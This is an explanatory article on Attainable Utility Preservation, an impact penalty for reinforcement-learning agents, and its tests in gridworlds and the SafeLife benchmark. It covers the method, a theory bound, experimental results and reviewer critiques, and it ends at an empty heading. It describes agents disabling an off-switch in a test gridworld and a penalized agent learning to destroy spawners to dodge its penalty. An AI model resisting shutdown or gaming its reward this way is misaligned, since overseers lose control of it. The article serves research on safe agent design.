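# Attainable Utility Preservation in SafeLife: testing whether impact penalties scale

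## Side effects, gridworlds and the SafeLife benchmark, 2016 to 2019

Attainable Utility Preservation (AUP) is a method for training artificial agents to do a task without damaging their surroundings. It subtracts an impact penalty from the agent's reward to discourage large effects of any kind. Unlike other impact penalties, AUP's penalty measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve goals other than its task, rather than how different the world looks afterwards.

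Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and his colleagues first tried Attainable Utility Preservation in gridworlds, toy environments where an agent moves around a small board of squares. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tested whether impact penalties scale by applying the method to SafeLife, a far larger game whose board can keep changing whether or not the agent acts.

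### The side effect problem

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) illustrate the problem of side effects with an office-cleaning robot. Its designers reward it only for cleaning, so when a vase stands on the quickest route to the next mess, the robot knocks it over to save a second. The designers can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such outcome in advance. The reward function assigns no value to anything the designers leave out, so an agent that optimizes it will accept any amount of damage to those things for a tiny gain on the task.

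A side effect is a change to the environment that the task did not require and the reward function does not cover. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, emphasized the word "unnecessary", because a robot carrying boxes could have walked around the vase it broke. But an agent making an omelette has to break eggs, so a ban on all irreversible actions would rule out the task as well as the damage.

Amodei and colleagues proposed penalizing "change to the environment" in general, but recognized that the difficulty was defining it. The obvious definition is the distance between the present state of the world and its initial state. They called this very naive, because an agent penalized this way would resist every change, including natural ones and those that other agents make. SafeLife's designers tried nearly the same penalty three years later.

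All of these agents learn by reinforcement learning. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. By trial and error it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor just below 1, so later rewards count for less. SafeLife's designers chose a factor of 0.97, which means a point 50 steps away counts about a fifth as much as a point now. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts well afterwards. An agent can store its Q-values in a table in a toy environment, but needs a neural network to estimate them in a large one. The first SafeLife agents used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a network to choose actions. PPO makes actions that turned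 out better than expected more likely, and limits how much each update changes the policy.

### From reachability to attainable utility

One way to measure impact is to check whether the agent could still return to its starting state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) showed that under this measure, breaking one vase makes the starting state unreachable and raises the penalty to its maximum, so breaking ninety-nine more adds nothing to the penalty.

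Their replacement, relative reachability, scores every possible state of the environment by how easily the agent could reach it. A state scores 1 if the agent is already there, slightly less for each step needed to reach it, and 0 if no route exists. The penalty is the average drop in these scores compared with a baseline. In a puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of small test environments, a box blocks the agent's path. The agent cannot exactly undo a push in either direction, but a push into the corner traps the box permanently and cuts off many more states than a push to the side. Relative reachability penalizes the corner push more, and in Krakovna and colleagues' tests the agent took the longer, safer route.

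The method scales poorly because it needs the reachability of every state from every other state, so the number of values grows with the square of the number of states. A billion states would require a billion billion values. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that the exact form was not tractable for anything more complex than a gridworld, and suggested sampling a set of representative states instead.

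They also showed how much an agent's behaviour depends on the penalty's baseline. In one of their environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry human. Agents whose relative-reachability or attainable-utility penalty used the starting state as its baseline took the sushi off the belt, because the human eating it would have counted as a change. Removing it brought them no closer to their goal. Using the world in which the agent had never acted as the baseline prevents this interference but creates a new fault. An agent tasked with rescuing a vase from the belt collects its reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase breaks in the baseline world.

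*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoided both faults by comparing each action with the no-op, the action of doing nothing, at that one time step. It measured impact with Q-values. The designer supplies auxiliary reward functions, which are used only to compute the penalty, and the agent learns Q-values for each. An action's penalty is the total amount by which it changes those Q-values relative to the no-op. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, unlike pacing the floor, which interferes with almost no goals. AUP doesn't require anyone to know the correct goal, but it assumes that the ability to achieve that goal rises and falls with the ability to achieve other goals. The first experiments tested this assumption to some extent by drawing the auxiliary rewards at random.

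AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, so it also penalizes an agent for disabling its off-switch. Disabling the switch lets the agent keep abilities it would otherwise have lost, which a penalty on losses alone would not discourage.

The tests consisted of five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid:

- pushing a crate into a corner
- bumping into a pacing human
- disabling an off-switch
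- rescuing a vase and then putting it back on the belt
- stopping a pallet on its way to a human

An agent without a penalty failed the first three. Relative reachability, with its original baseline and a penalty only on losses, failed the off-switch and vase tests. The full version of AUP passed all five. It used 30 random auxiliary rewards by default, but Turner and colleagues found that five were enough. This is good evidence that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals are correlated, at least on boards this small.

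The version of AUP that passed all five tests had a perfect model of its environment and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned purely from experience failed the off-switch test, because a one-step comparison doesn't fully capture the delayed effect of disabling the switch. Turner and colleagues also expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used AUP's no-op baseline and penalized any change, as AUP does. AUP's better results therefore came from design choices that either method could adopt. Its real advantage was efficiency, since it needs one set of Q-values per auxiliary reward instead of a table of all pairs of states.

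SafeLife's designers noticed that the no-op baseline has a weakness too. For an agent driving a car, the least disruptive choice by this measure may be to take its hands off the wheel.

### How SafeLife works

Toy boards of this kind each have dozens of states and one built-in side effect. In *Introducing SafeLife*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) objected that researchers could easily overfit a method to such boards. They worked at the nonprofit Partnership on AI and released SafeLife that December as a harder test. Its benchmark levels measure 26 by 26 squares, which would allow about 10^203 arrangements even if each square could only be alive or dead.

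SafeLife's physics comes from John Conway's Game of Life. Every cell on a grid is alive or dead, and all cells update together at each time step. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive. A living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three living neighbours. Every other cell stays the same. Some patterns never change, some oscillate, and some travel across the board. A small disturbance can grow into large, unpredictable changes.

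SafeLife adds an agent with nine actions: it can move in four directions, create or destroy a living cell in any of the four adjacent squares, or do nothing. The agent also freezes the eight cells around it, which neither die nor come alive while it stands there. Without this rule, a single new cell would die of isolation before the agent could place a second. Turner and colleagues noted that the rule also lets the agent disrupt a moving pattern just by walking up to it. The board can also contain walls, movable crates and permanently living "trees". Some levels have spawners, cells that keep producing new yellow life at random, so the board never settles and no two runs are the same.

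In SafeLife's append levels, the agent builds living cells on blue goal squares. In prune levels it removes red cells, and in navigation levels it only has to reach the exit. The suffix "still" marks boards that do not change by themselves, and "spawn" marks boards with spawners. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) awards three points for each new cell on a goal square, one for each red cell removed and one for reaching the exit. The agent loses the points if its work is undone. On benchmark levels the exit opens once the agent has finished half of its task, so it can skip the risky half.

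Green cells don't affect the agent's reward. They sit next to the goals or among the red cells, often in fragile patterns, and serve the same purpose as the vase. Wainwright and Eckersley did not allow training penalties to single out green cells, since that would tell the agent which side effects will be tested. The damage is avoidable. On a later version of the benchmark, where a perfect agent scores close to 100 and an idle one scores zero, Partnership on AI's *SafeLife* reports scores in the low to mid 90s for practised human players.

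### Scoring the damage

SafeLife's side effect score compares the board's future after the agent has acted with its future if the agent had never acted. The board changes by itself, so a before-and-after comparison would attribute every change to the agent. When an episode ends, the software runs the board for another 1,000 steps without the agent and maps green density, meaning how often each square holds a green cell. It then runs a copy of the starting board without the agent to the same point in time and maps green density over the next 1,000 steps.

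The score is the earth-mover distance between the maps, which is the least work needed to turn one into the other by moving density, so zero is a perfect score. Shifting a cell by one square adds about 0.2, shifting it by five squares adds about 0.76, and no shift adds more than 1. Creating or removing a cell adds exactly 1.

In *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh give a small example in which a board holds seven green cells in stable patterns. The agent places one grey cell beside a four-cell pattern, which collapses within a few steps, and disturbs no other green cells. Four units of density are lost and nothing has moved, so the distance is 4. Dividing by the seven cells that would have survived without the agent gives a normalized score of 4/7, or about 0.57. Destroying every green cell scores 1, and an agent that causes extra green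 cells to grow can score above 1. Wainwright and Eckersley published normalized scores, while Turner and colleagues later used the raw distance, which increases by roughly 4 when the agent disturbs one green pattern.

### The 2019 baselines

Wainwright and Eckersley first trained agents with PPO, rewarding them only for points. These agents became competent within two million steps. Their side effects fell by 30 to 50 percent early in training, as they moved from random actions to purposeful play, but then stopped falling even as the agents became more skilled. One agent learned to clear away green patterns because that left more room to build.

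Wainwright and Eckersley then added a starting-state penalty, close to the one Amodei and colleagues had dismissed in 2016. The agent loses λ in reward each time a cell changes from its initial value and regains it if the cell changes back, with exceptions for goal squares and the agent's own position. Wainwright and Eckersley did not expect the penalty to do well on changing boards, and chose it partly because it needs no simulation of the environment. Each trained agent played 100 fixed levels ten times, with a limit of 1,000 steps per episode. In the results below, performance is the share of available points the agent earned.

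| Task | λ | Performance | Mean episode length | Green side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| append-still | 0 | 0.48 | 499 | 0.35 |
| append-still | 1.0 | 0.42 | 773 | 0.21 |
| append-still | 2.0 | 0.27 | 978 | 0.13 |
| prune-still | 0 | 0.76 | 69 | 0.27 |
| prune-still | 1.0 | 0.70 | 153 | 0.19 |
| append-spawn | 0 | 0.48 | 867 | 0.27 |
| append-spawn | 1.0 | 0.29 | 996 | 0.23 |
| append-spawn | 1.5 | 0.03 | 1,001 | 0.07 |
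| prune-spawn | 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 |
| prune-spawn | 0.5 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.23 |

The penalty partly works on still boards. Raising λ from 0 to 1.0 on append-still cut green side effects from 0.35 to 0.21, while performance fell from 0.48 to 0.42. The agent was still some way from safe, and its side effects varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 at each setting. Stronger penalties made the agent safer mostly by making it do less.

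The method fails on levels with spawners. On append-spawn, a penalty of 1.5 cut performance from 0.48 to 0.03. Green side effects fell too, to 0.07, as expected of an agent that does almost nothing. On prune-spawn, the agent still earned most of its points at λ = 0.5, but its disruption of the yellow patterns rose from 0.09 to 0.91 because it had learned to destroy the spawners. Every new yellow cell counted as a departure from the starting state, and destroying the spawners was the easiest way to avoid further penalties. The penalty had caused a large side effect of its own, the same fault the sushi agent showed on a smaller board.

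The long episodes have a related cause. Wainwright and Eckersley trained their agents on an unbroken series of levels, so an agent that took the exit arrived on a new board and was penalized for new changes that it had not caused. It incurred a smaller penalty by staying where it was. The penalty also fluctuated with the random growth of the yellow cells, and this noise obscured the reward for the task.

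Performance fell most on navigation levels, because the only reward there comes at the exit. These levels mix fragile green oscillators with yellow patterns that grow back after a disturbance, so a safe agent should walk through the yellow. Without a penalty, agents completed 64.0 percent of the levels and did heavy damage, with a green score of 0.62 (higher is worse). A penalty of 0.1 cut completion to 6.7 percent, and the green score was still 0.65. At 0.2, completion fell to 3.4 percent and the green score rose to 0.75. Because the penalty counts changed cells, it cannot distinguish patterns that will grow back from those that won't, and it penalizes the agent for changes to either kind even when the agent stands still.

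Wainwright and Eckersley concluded that a better penalty would have to distinguish the agent's own effects from the board's natural changes. AUP tries to do this by comparing the agent's action with a no-op, and they listed AUP and relative reachability as promising candidates. They wrote that both methods needed further research before they could handle environments with large, changing state spaces.

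## How AUP was adapted to SafeLife in 2020

In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues still penalized the agent for changing its ability to achieve auxiliary goals, which is the core of AUP. They had to replace the gridworld method of choosing those goals and learning their Q-values, because it does not work on a board with billions of possible states.

### The penalized reward

An AUP agent learns from the primary reward minus a penalty:

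R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ / n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

Here s is the current state, a is the agent's action and R(s, a) is the primary reward. The sum runs over n auxiliary reward functions. Qᵢ(s, a) and Qᵢ(s, no-op) are the Q-values of action a and of the no-op for auxiliary reward i. The weight λ sets how heavily the average change in Q-value is penalized.

SafeLife agents use a single auxiliary reward by default, so the penalty is λ times the absolute difference between the auxiliary Q-values of the action and the no-op. Suppose the Q-value is 20 for the no-op and 14 for a step into a green pattern. With λ at 0.1, the penalty for that step is 0.6. A step with a Q-value of 26 would receive the same penalty, and the no-op's penalty is always zero.

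AUP penalizes gains to stop the agent from disabling its off-switch. Turner and colleagues tested a version that penalized only losses, and it failed the off-switch gridworld but passed the other four. SafeLife has no off-switch, but penalizing both gains and losses is still useful there. The auxiliary goal is arbitrary, so destroying a green pattern could make that goal easier or harder to achieve.

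The SafeLife formula omits the 2019 version's division of the penalty by the sum of the no-op's Q-values. That division made the penalty roughly independent of the size of the auxiliary rewards, but it required those rewards to be positive, which the SafeLife method doesn't guarantee. Without the division, doubling the auxiliary reward doubles the penalty, so the same λ can produce a mild penalty with one auxiliary reward and a severe one with another.

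### Why the gridworld recipe fails

In the gridworlds, Turner and colleagues gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1 and stored the Q-values in a table. The agent filled in the table by Q-learning, which after each step moves the table entry towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. This works on a board with a few dozen states because the agent visits each of them many times in 6,000 short episodes.

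SafeLife has billions of states, according to Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which includes the SafeLife work. With one billion states and nine actions, a table with one entry for each state-action pair would need nine billion entries. A training run of five million steps could update at most one entry in 1,800, and it would update most of those only once.

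A neural network can estimate values for states it has never encountered only if similar states tend to have similar values. Giving each state an independent random reward removes most of that regularity. Changing a single cell produces a new state with an unrelated reward, so the network would have to memorize the rewards one by one. Turner and colleagues needed an auxiliary reward function that was still arbitrary but gave similar rewards to similar screens.

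### Learning an auxiliary goal from random play

In their conference talk, Turner and colleagues described the new procedure as three steps. The agent learns to compress the game screen into one number, learns Q-values for that number, and then trains on the penalized reward. It does all three on a curriculum of eight randomly generated levels. The whole procedure takes five million time steps, the same as the PPO agent's training.

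For the first 100,000 steps the agent acts at random, spending 12,500 steps in each level, and the software saves the screens. Each screen shows the 25 by 25 squares around the agent, drawn as 350 by 350 pixels in three colours. The software shrinks the image by averaging neighbouring pixels, then converts it to greyscale, so green cells differ from other cells only in brightness.

Turner and colleagues used these screens to train a variational autoencoder. One neural network, the encoder, compresses each screen into a few numbers, and a second, the decoder, rebuilds the screen from them. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt screens and keeps the compressed numbers close to a standard distribution. The autoencoder was a continuous Bernoulli type, which is designed for pixels of any brightness between 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary Bernoulli model assumes that every pixel is fully on or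 fully off.

By default the encoder outputs a single number, which becomes the auxiliary reward. An agent pursuing the auxiliary goal gets 0.8 points for a screen that the encoder maps to 0.8. What the number measures depends on which differences between screens helped the decoder most. Nobody chose it, and nothing in the training identifies green cells as important. If the encoder outputs several numbers, the auxiliary reward is their weighted sum, with random weights between 0 and 1.

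Next, an agent spends one million steps learning to maximize this auxiliary reward in the same levels. PPO normally trains a network to estimate the value of each state, but AUP has to compare an action with the no-op, so Turner and colleagues changed the network to estimate the value of each action instead. The formula assumes the Q-values of an agent that pursues the auxiliary goal perfectly. After a million steps, the network can only approximate those values, and any error in its estimates directly affects the penalty.

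A new agent then trains with PPO on the penalized reward for the remaining 3.9 million steps. After each action, the software looks up the auxiliary Q-values of that action and of the no-op, and subtracts λ times the difference from the primary reward. The auxiliary Q-network stays fixed, unlike in the gridworlds, where the agent learned the auxiliary Q-values and its policy together. Fixing the network keeps the penalty from shifting during training, but it also leaves the network's estimates uncorrected for situations that only the new agent reaches.

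During these 3.9 million steps, λ rises linearly from 0.001 to 0.1. At first the penalty is almost negligible, so the agent learns the task. As λ grows, the agent has to earn the same reward with fewer side effects. If the penalty becomes too large too soon, the agent has no time to adapt its policy and avoids the penalty by choosing the no-op.

Turner and colleagues changed this schedule for two of their four tasks. On append-still, every agent trained for an extra million steps. On append-spawn, the AUP agent first trained on the penalized reward for two million steps in an easier task without spawners, then for 1.9 million steps on append-spawn. The autoencoder and the auxiliary Q-network trained on both tasks.

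The method uses no more game steps than PPO, but a trial took eight GPU-hours instead of six because processing the screens took a lot of computation.

The paper is inconsistent about two settings. Its description of the training gives the autoencoder 100 passes through the saved screens, while its list of settings gives 50. It also gives the starting value of λ as both 0.001 and 0.01. The difference in λ could matter more, since a tenfold stronger penalty at the start would undermine the purpose of raising λ slowly. Turner's thesis repeats both inconsistencies, so anyone reproducing the experiment would have to check the published code.

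### A random projection instead of an encoder

Turner and colleagues also tested a variant without the autoencoder to see whether it was necessary. This random-projection variant gives each pixel of the shrunken screen a fixed random weight between 0 and 1 at the start of training. The auxiliary reward is the weighted sum of the pixels, in effect a weighted measure of the screen's brightness. Similar screens still receive similar rewards, so a network can learn the Q-values.

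This variant doesn't need the 100,000 random steps. It learns its auxiliary Q-values for one million steps and trains on the penalized reward for four million.

Turner's thesis lists a λ of 0.001 for the random-projection variant, a hundredth of the main method's final value. The variant may have needed a smaller weight because a sum over many pixels can be much larger than one encoder output. Any difference in results between the variant and the encoder version could therefore come from the auxiliary reward, the strength of the penalty or both.

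### What the theory proves

In the final version of the paper, Turner and colleagues prove one result about the penalty. Proposition 1 gives an upper bound on how much an action can change the agent's ability to achieve a goal if the agent can easily reverse that action.

Take a board that changes deterministically. Suppose an action leads to one state and the no-op leads to another, and the agent can get from either state to the other within k steps. For any auxiliary reward between 0 and 1, the best attainable values of the two states then differ by at most

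(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor.

In the proof, an agent starts in the worse of the two states. It can always travel to the better one and continue from there. In the worst case it earns nothing for k steps, and the delay multiplies everything it earns afterwards by γᵏ. It therefore loses at most a fraction 1 − γᵏ of the better state's value. That value can't exceed 1 / (1 − γ), the value of earning one point at every step forever.

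To turn this difference into a penalty, multiply it by λ, and by γ once more because both states lie one step in the future. SafeLife's discount factor of 0.97 gives these limits:

| Steps between the two states | Largest difference in value | Largest penalty at λ = 0.001 | Largest penalty at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.097 |
| 10 | 8.75 | 0.008 | 0.85 |
| No way back | up to 33.3 | 0.032 | 3.23 |

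At the final value of λ, the penalty for an action that the agent can reverse in one step is at most about a tenth of a point. The penalty for an irreversible action can reach 3.23 points, slightly more than the three points SafeLife awards for a new cell on a goal square. But small penalties accumulate, and fifty reversible actions, each with the maximum penalty for a reversible action, would total 4.85 points before discounting.

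These figures assume an auxiliary reward between 0 and 1, but the real encoder's output may fall outside that range. If it ranged from −2 to 2, every limit in the table would be four times as large.

The proposition also requires that the agent can return to exactly the same state. On levels with spawners, random yellow growth makes this practically impossible to guarantee, even if the agent only steps left and then right. The proposition therefore gives no useful limit below the general maximum of 33.3 on those levels.

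A more basic gap is that Proposition 1 sets only an upper limit on the penalty. It shows that easily reversible actions can't be penalized heavily, but not that harmful actions are penalized at all. An auxiliary reward that gave every screen the same value would satisfy the proposition, yet its penalty would always be zero, even if the agent destroyed every green cell.

The version that Turner and colleagues submitted to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, included theorems giving upper and lower limits on the average penalty over many random auxiliary rewards, before weighting by λ. The theorem titled "Movement penalties are small" showed that this average stays below 1 if the agent can move between the two states in one step. Another, titled "Power-shift penalties are large", showed that the average is at least as large as the change in the agent's average ability to earn those rewards.

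One of the conference's reviewers objected that the paper by Turner and colleagues never specified what counted as "small" or "large". The first theorem covered only deterministic moves, and the general upper limit was at least 20 for any discount factor above 0.95. The second theorem did not show that its lower limit was large, since a change in average ability can itself be tiny. Two other reviewers thought the theory added little insight to the experiments.

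The meta-review of Turner and colleagues' submission recommended acceptance for the experimental results and relayed a suggestion to replace the theory section with experimental detail. Turner and colleagues largely followed this advice, removing the theorems and keeping only Proposition 1, in an appendix. The cuts made the paper clearer but also removed its only lower limit on the penalty.

That lower limit would not have explained the SafeLife method anyway, because it applies to an average over many random rewards and the SafeLife agent uses only one. Turner and colleagues suggested that destroying patterns probably lowers the agent's ability to achieve any particular goal, because it lowers the agent's ability to achieve a wide range of goals. This is plausible, but they did not prove it for the encoder's reward.

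Turner's thesis later restored a lower limit and added a bound on how many random auxiliary rewards a designer would have to sample to approximate the average penalty. But Turner listed "Why does AUP work at all?" as the most obvious open question.

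## What the 2020 experiments found

The theory did not predict how well AUP would do in SafeLife, so the case for the method rested on experiments. Turner and colleagues compared five conditions:

- the PPO agent, with no penalty
- a DQN agent, also without a penalty, which uses an older algorithm that learns a Q-value for every action and picks the highest
- the AUP agent, with the encoder's output as its auxiliary reward
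- the random-projection variant
- an agent with the starting-state penalty

The experiments tested each condition on four tasks: append-still-easy, append-still, append-spawn and prune-still-easy. Append-still has more green cells to damage than append-still-easy. The experiments left out navigation levels, where the starting-state penalty had done worst in 2019.

For each task, Turner and colleagues generated four curricula of eight levels. They trained each condition five times on three of the curricula and three times on the fourth, with a new random seed each time, for a total of 18 runs. They didn't train the DQN agent on the fourth curriculum, so it had 15 runs. They tuned their settings only on append-still-easy, so the other three tasks test whether those settings work elsewhere.

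Turner and colleagues scored every agent on the levels it had trained on. The submitted version of their paper did not mention this, and one reviewer called it crucial to specify. The final version does specify it, but the main comparison still has no test on unseen levels. By the end of training, an agent has played each of its eight levels hundreds of times, so the main results can't show whether it would spare green cells on a new one.

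### Results by task

The table gives the AUP agent's results at the end of training, compared with the PPO agent's.

| Task | Side effects | Reward | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 27.8% of PPO's | higher | not stated |
| prune-still-easy | about 75% | about equal | not stated |
| append-still | 63% | lower | about 780 steps against 472 |
| append-spawn | 39% | 111% | 67% |

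On append-still-easy, the AUP agent started learning the task only at step 1.1 million, after the encoder and the auxiliary Q-network had finished training. Even so, it matched the PPO agent's reward by step 2.5 million and passed it by 2.8 million. The DQN agent learned more slowly but eventually earned more reward than either.

The append-still result is harder to interpret because the AUP agent did less damage but also earned less reward and took 65 percent longer per episode. Some of the reduction in damage may come from doing less, since standing still incurs no penalty. But in one randomly chosen recording from this task, both the AUP agent and the PPO agent collected points and then stalled.

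Append-spawn gave the best evidence for AUP, because the agent did less damage, earned more reward and finished sooner. It is also the only one of the four tasks with spawners, so comparing each action with a no-op should help most there. With that comparison, yellow cells that would have grown anyway don't count against the agent.

The starting-state penalty did much better than AUP on side effects in prune-still-easy and somewhat better in append-still, but its agent earned less reward than the AUP agent on all three still tasks. Nothing on a still board changes unless the agent changes it, so a penalty on changed cells comes close to penalizing the side effect score directly. Turner and colleagues attribute the lower reward to the method penalizing every change equally, including harmless ones such as pushing a crate that the agent could later push back. With spawners, the method failed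 as it had in 2019, and the agent wandered erratically and usually earned nothing.

The random-projection variant gave uneven results. On prune-still-easy it matched the PPO agent on both reward and side effects, so its penalty had no benefit. On append-still it did slightly worse than the AUP agent on both measures. On append-still-easy it earned as much reward as the agent with the starting-state penalty but caused as many side effects as the DQN agent.

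The paper contradicts itself about how the random-projection variant did on append-spawn. One sentence says that the variant and DQN both did "extremely poorly", while another says that the variant matched the AUP agent's reward and had 48 percent fewer side effects than the PPO agent. The first sentence is probably left over from an earlier version, in which Turner and colleagues reported that the variant completely failed to learn this task. The final version's discussion also describes the variant as working well on append-spawn. Turner reprinted both sentences in his thesis.

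### More runs, smaller effects

The earlier version of Turner and colleagues' paper used three trials per task. One reviewer objected that the learning curves overlapped heavily, making it unclear how much AUP's advantage mattered. In response, the final version used 18 runs, and several results changed considerably.

On append-still-easy, Turner and colleagues first reported that the AUP agent had less than a twentieth of the PPO agent's side effects, but the final figure is more than a quarter. On append-still, they first reported that the AUP agent's episodes were half as long as the PPO agent's, and suggested that AUP's small penalties for movement might be the reason. In the final version, the AUP agent's episodes are much longer than the PPO agent's, so that explanation is no longer needed. The append-spawn result held up best. The AUP agent's reward advantage fell from 31 percent to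 11 percent, but its side effects also fell, from 46 percent of the PPO agent's to 39 percent.

The obvious explanation is chance, given the small sample, but a change of settings may have contributed. The earlier version gives the final value of λ as 0.01 in its main text and 0.1 in its appendix.

The same reviewer asked what a score of 46 percent meant in practice. In response, the final version includes the rule of thumb of about 4 points per disturbed green pattern. Another reviewer asked whether an agent might overfit its single auxiliary reward if training continued, and so do more damage. The team extended three runs per task from 5 million steps to 15 million. The AUP agent's side effects fell by 24 percent on append-still-easy, 53 percent on append-still and 12 percent on prune-still-easy, but rose by 17 percent on append-spawn. Three runs per task are too few to settle whether longer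 training causes such overfitting, but the results suggest that the append-still agent had not finished learning.

### What happens when the settings change

Turner and colleagues also varied the method's main settings on append-still-easy. Each result averages the last 100 episodes of 15 runs, five on each of three curricula.

| Setting | Side effect score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO agent | 4.25 | 31.4 |
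| AUP default: final λ of 0.1, one auxiliary reward | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| Final λ of 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 |
| Final λ of 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| Final λ of 5 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Two auxiliary rewards | 2.42 | 29.6 |
| Four auxiliary rewards | 3.77 | 9.6 |
| Eight auxiliary rewards | 1.27 | 0.2 |

By the rule of thumb, the PPO agent disturbs about one green pattern per episode, while the default AUP agent disturbs about one every two episodes and earns almost as much reward. Raising λ from its default of 0.1 to 0.5 cuts side effects by another 55 percent but also cuts reward by 61 percent, and at a λ of 5 the agent stops moving. Above the default, the agent becomes safer mainly by doing less, as it did under the 2019 penalty. The useful range of λ seems narrow, and a designer who can't measure side effects would have trouble finding it.

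The sweep's result also differs from the main comparison's on the same task at the same default settings. The AUP agent has 52 percent of the PPO agent's side effects in the sweep and 27.8 percent in the main comparison. The 27.8 percent comes from smoothed learning curves averaged over 18 runs on four curricula, whereas the 52 percent comes from the last 100 episodes of 15 runs on three curricula.

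Smoothing alone seems unlikely to produce a gap this large, and the choice of levels is a more likely cause. Turner and colleagues found that AUP's performance varied considerably between curricula, and with only three or four sets of levels, one difficult set can change the average a lot. AUP seems to have removed between half and three quarters of the damage on the task they had tuned it for.

An earlier version of the sweep had a worse problem because it used only the last episode of each run. It gave the default AUP agent a side effect score of about zero, which a reviewer of Turner and colleagues' submission found "very suspicious" because the same agent's learning curve was clearly above zero. Averaging over 100 episodes resolved the discrepancy and led to the removal of the claim that AUP matched PPO "without any of the side effects".

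### Training on more levels

The sweep also varied the number of levels in the curriculum and the number of values the encoder outputs. In the largest curriculum, every episode used a new level. This is the closest the experiments come to a test on unseen levels, since the agent can't memorize a level it plays only once.

| Levels | PPO: side effects / reward | AUP, 1 encoder output | AUP, 16 encoder outputs |
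|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.25 / 31.4 | 2.19 / 30.9 | 2.91 / 35.4 |
| 16 | 4.45 / 31.6 | 2.89 / 25.3 | 4.25 / 28.1 |
| 32 | 4.12 / 33.5 | 3.01 / 25.5 | 3.93 / 29.3 |
| New level every episode | 5.04 / 32.1 | 3.93 / 26.1 | 3.95 / 32.0 |

AUP's advantage shrinks as the levels become more varied. With a new level every episode, the default AUP agent had 22 percent fewer side effects than the PPO agent and earned 19 percent less reward. The agent with 16 encoder outputs achieved the same reduction without losing reward, but 16 was the best of the four encoder sizes Turner and colleagues tried, so luck may have helped. Every AUP setting in this part of the sweep scored lower on side effects than the PPO agent with the same number of levels, though some margins were tiny, such as 4.05 against 4.12 with 64 encoder outputs and 32 levels.

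In the earlier version, Turner and colleagues blamed the decline on PPO, which they thought generalized poorly to new levels. A reviewer pointed out that the PPO agent's own results barely changed, and the final figures show the same. The final version suggests instead that a single number can't describe so many levels, which would make the auxiliary reward noisy. That would explain why using 16 outputs leads to more reward than using one when every level is new. But 16 outputs also lead to more reward with only eight levels, where a single number should be enough, so the suggestion is weakly supported at best.

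### Why one auxiliary reward was enough

AUP needed about five auxiliary rewards to work reliably in the gridworlds, but only one in SafeLife, which is vastly larger. Turner and colleagues suspect this is because the values of different goals are strongly correlated. If so, almost any goal can serve as a proxy for the others.

The random-projection variant gives this idea some support, since it used a different arbitrary goal and also reduced side effects on append-spawn. It had no effect on prune-still-easy, but its λ was a hundredth of the AUP agent's final value, so the choice of goal may not explain that result.

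Turner and colleagues ran a more direct test after a reviewer asked whether the primary reward could serve as the auxiliary reward. The resulting agent earned about as much reward as the PPO agent and did about as much damage, so changes in its ability to earn the primary reward did not correspond to side effects.

This counts against the strong form of the hypothesis, that any goal will do. Destroying green cells has little effect on an agent's ability to collect points that don't depend on them, but the encoder computes its number from the whole screen, including the green cells. AUP may therefore need a goal that is sensitive to whatever the designer wants to protect.

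### Why more auxiliary rewards did worse

Adding auxiliary rewards should make the penalty more representative. In SafeLife, however, the AUP agent with four auxiliary rewards caused 89 percent of the PPO agent's side effects and earned less than a third of its reward. With eight, it earned almost no reward and still caused some side effects. Turner and colleagues were surprised by these results and hoped that a better understanding of the auxiliary Q-networks would explain them.

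The sweep probably didn't test more goals, because it increased the number of auxiliary rewards while keeping the encoder at its default of one output. By the paper's description, each auxiliary reward is then either that output or a positive multiple of it. All eight rewards would express the same goal, and the only meaningful differences would come from errors in eight separately trained Q-networks. Those errors can't cancel, because the penalty averages absolute differences. But averaging shouldn't make them larger either, so the collapse in reward remains unexplained. A proper test would use several auxiliary rewards and an encoder with several outputs.

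Larger encoders had a different problem. With eight levels, the side effect score rose from 2.19 with one output to 2.52 with four and 2.91 with 16, then fell to 2.49 with 64. Turner and colleagues showed that agents had more trouble learning to pursue the higher-dimensional rewards, and presumed that their Q-values were poor as a result. A reviewer had objected that the experiment could not separate the effect of a richer goal from that of badly estimated values. The final version still doesn't separate them, though training the auxiliary networks for longer might have done so.

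### Why the spawner task went better

AUP removed 61 percent of the PPO agent's side effects on append-spawn but only about 25 percent on prune-still-easy, which looks like the easier task. The team listed this gap among its open questions.

One possible reason is that agents on append-spawn first spent two million steps on append-still-easy, the task with the tuned settings, and the encoder saw both tasks. Another is that pruning requires destroying living cells, which is also how an agent does damage. The encoder sees the board in greyscale, so removing a red cell and removing a green one may change the auxiliary Q-values in similar ways, and the penalty would then discourage both. Building cells is easier to tell apart from destroying them. The paper does not test either explanation.

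### Whether the penalty helps the agent learn

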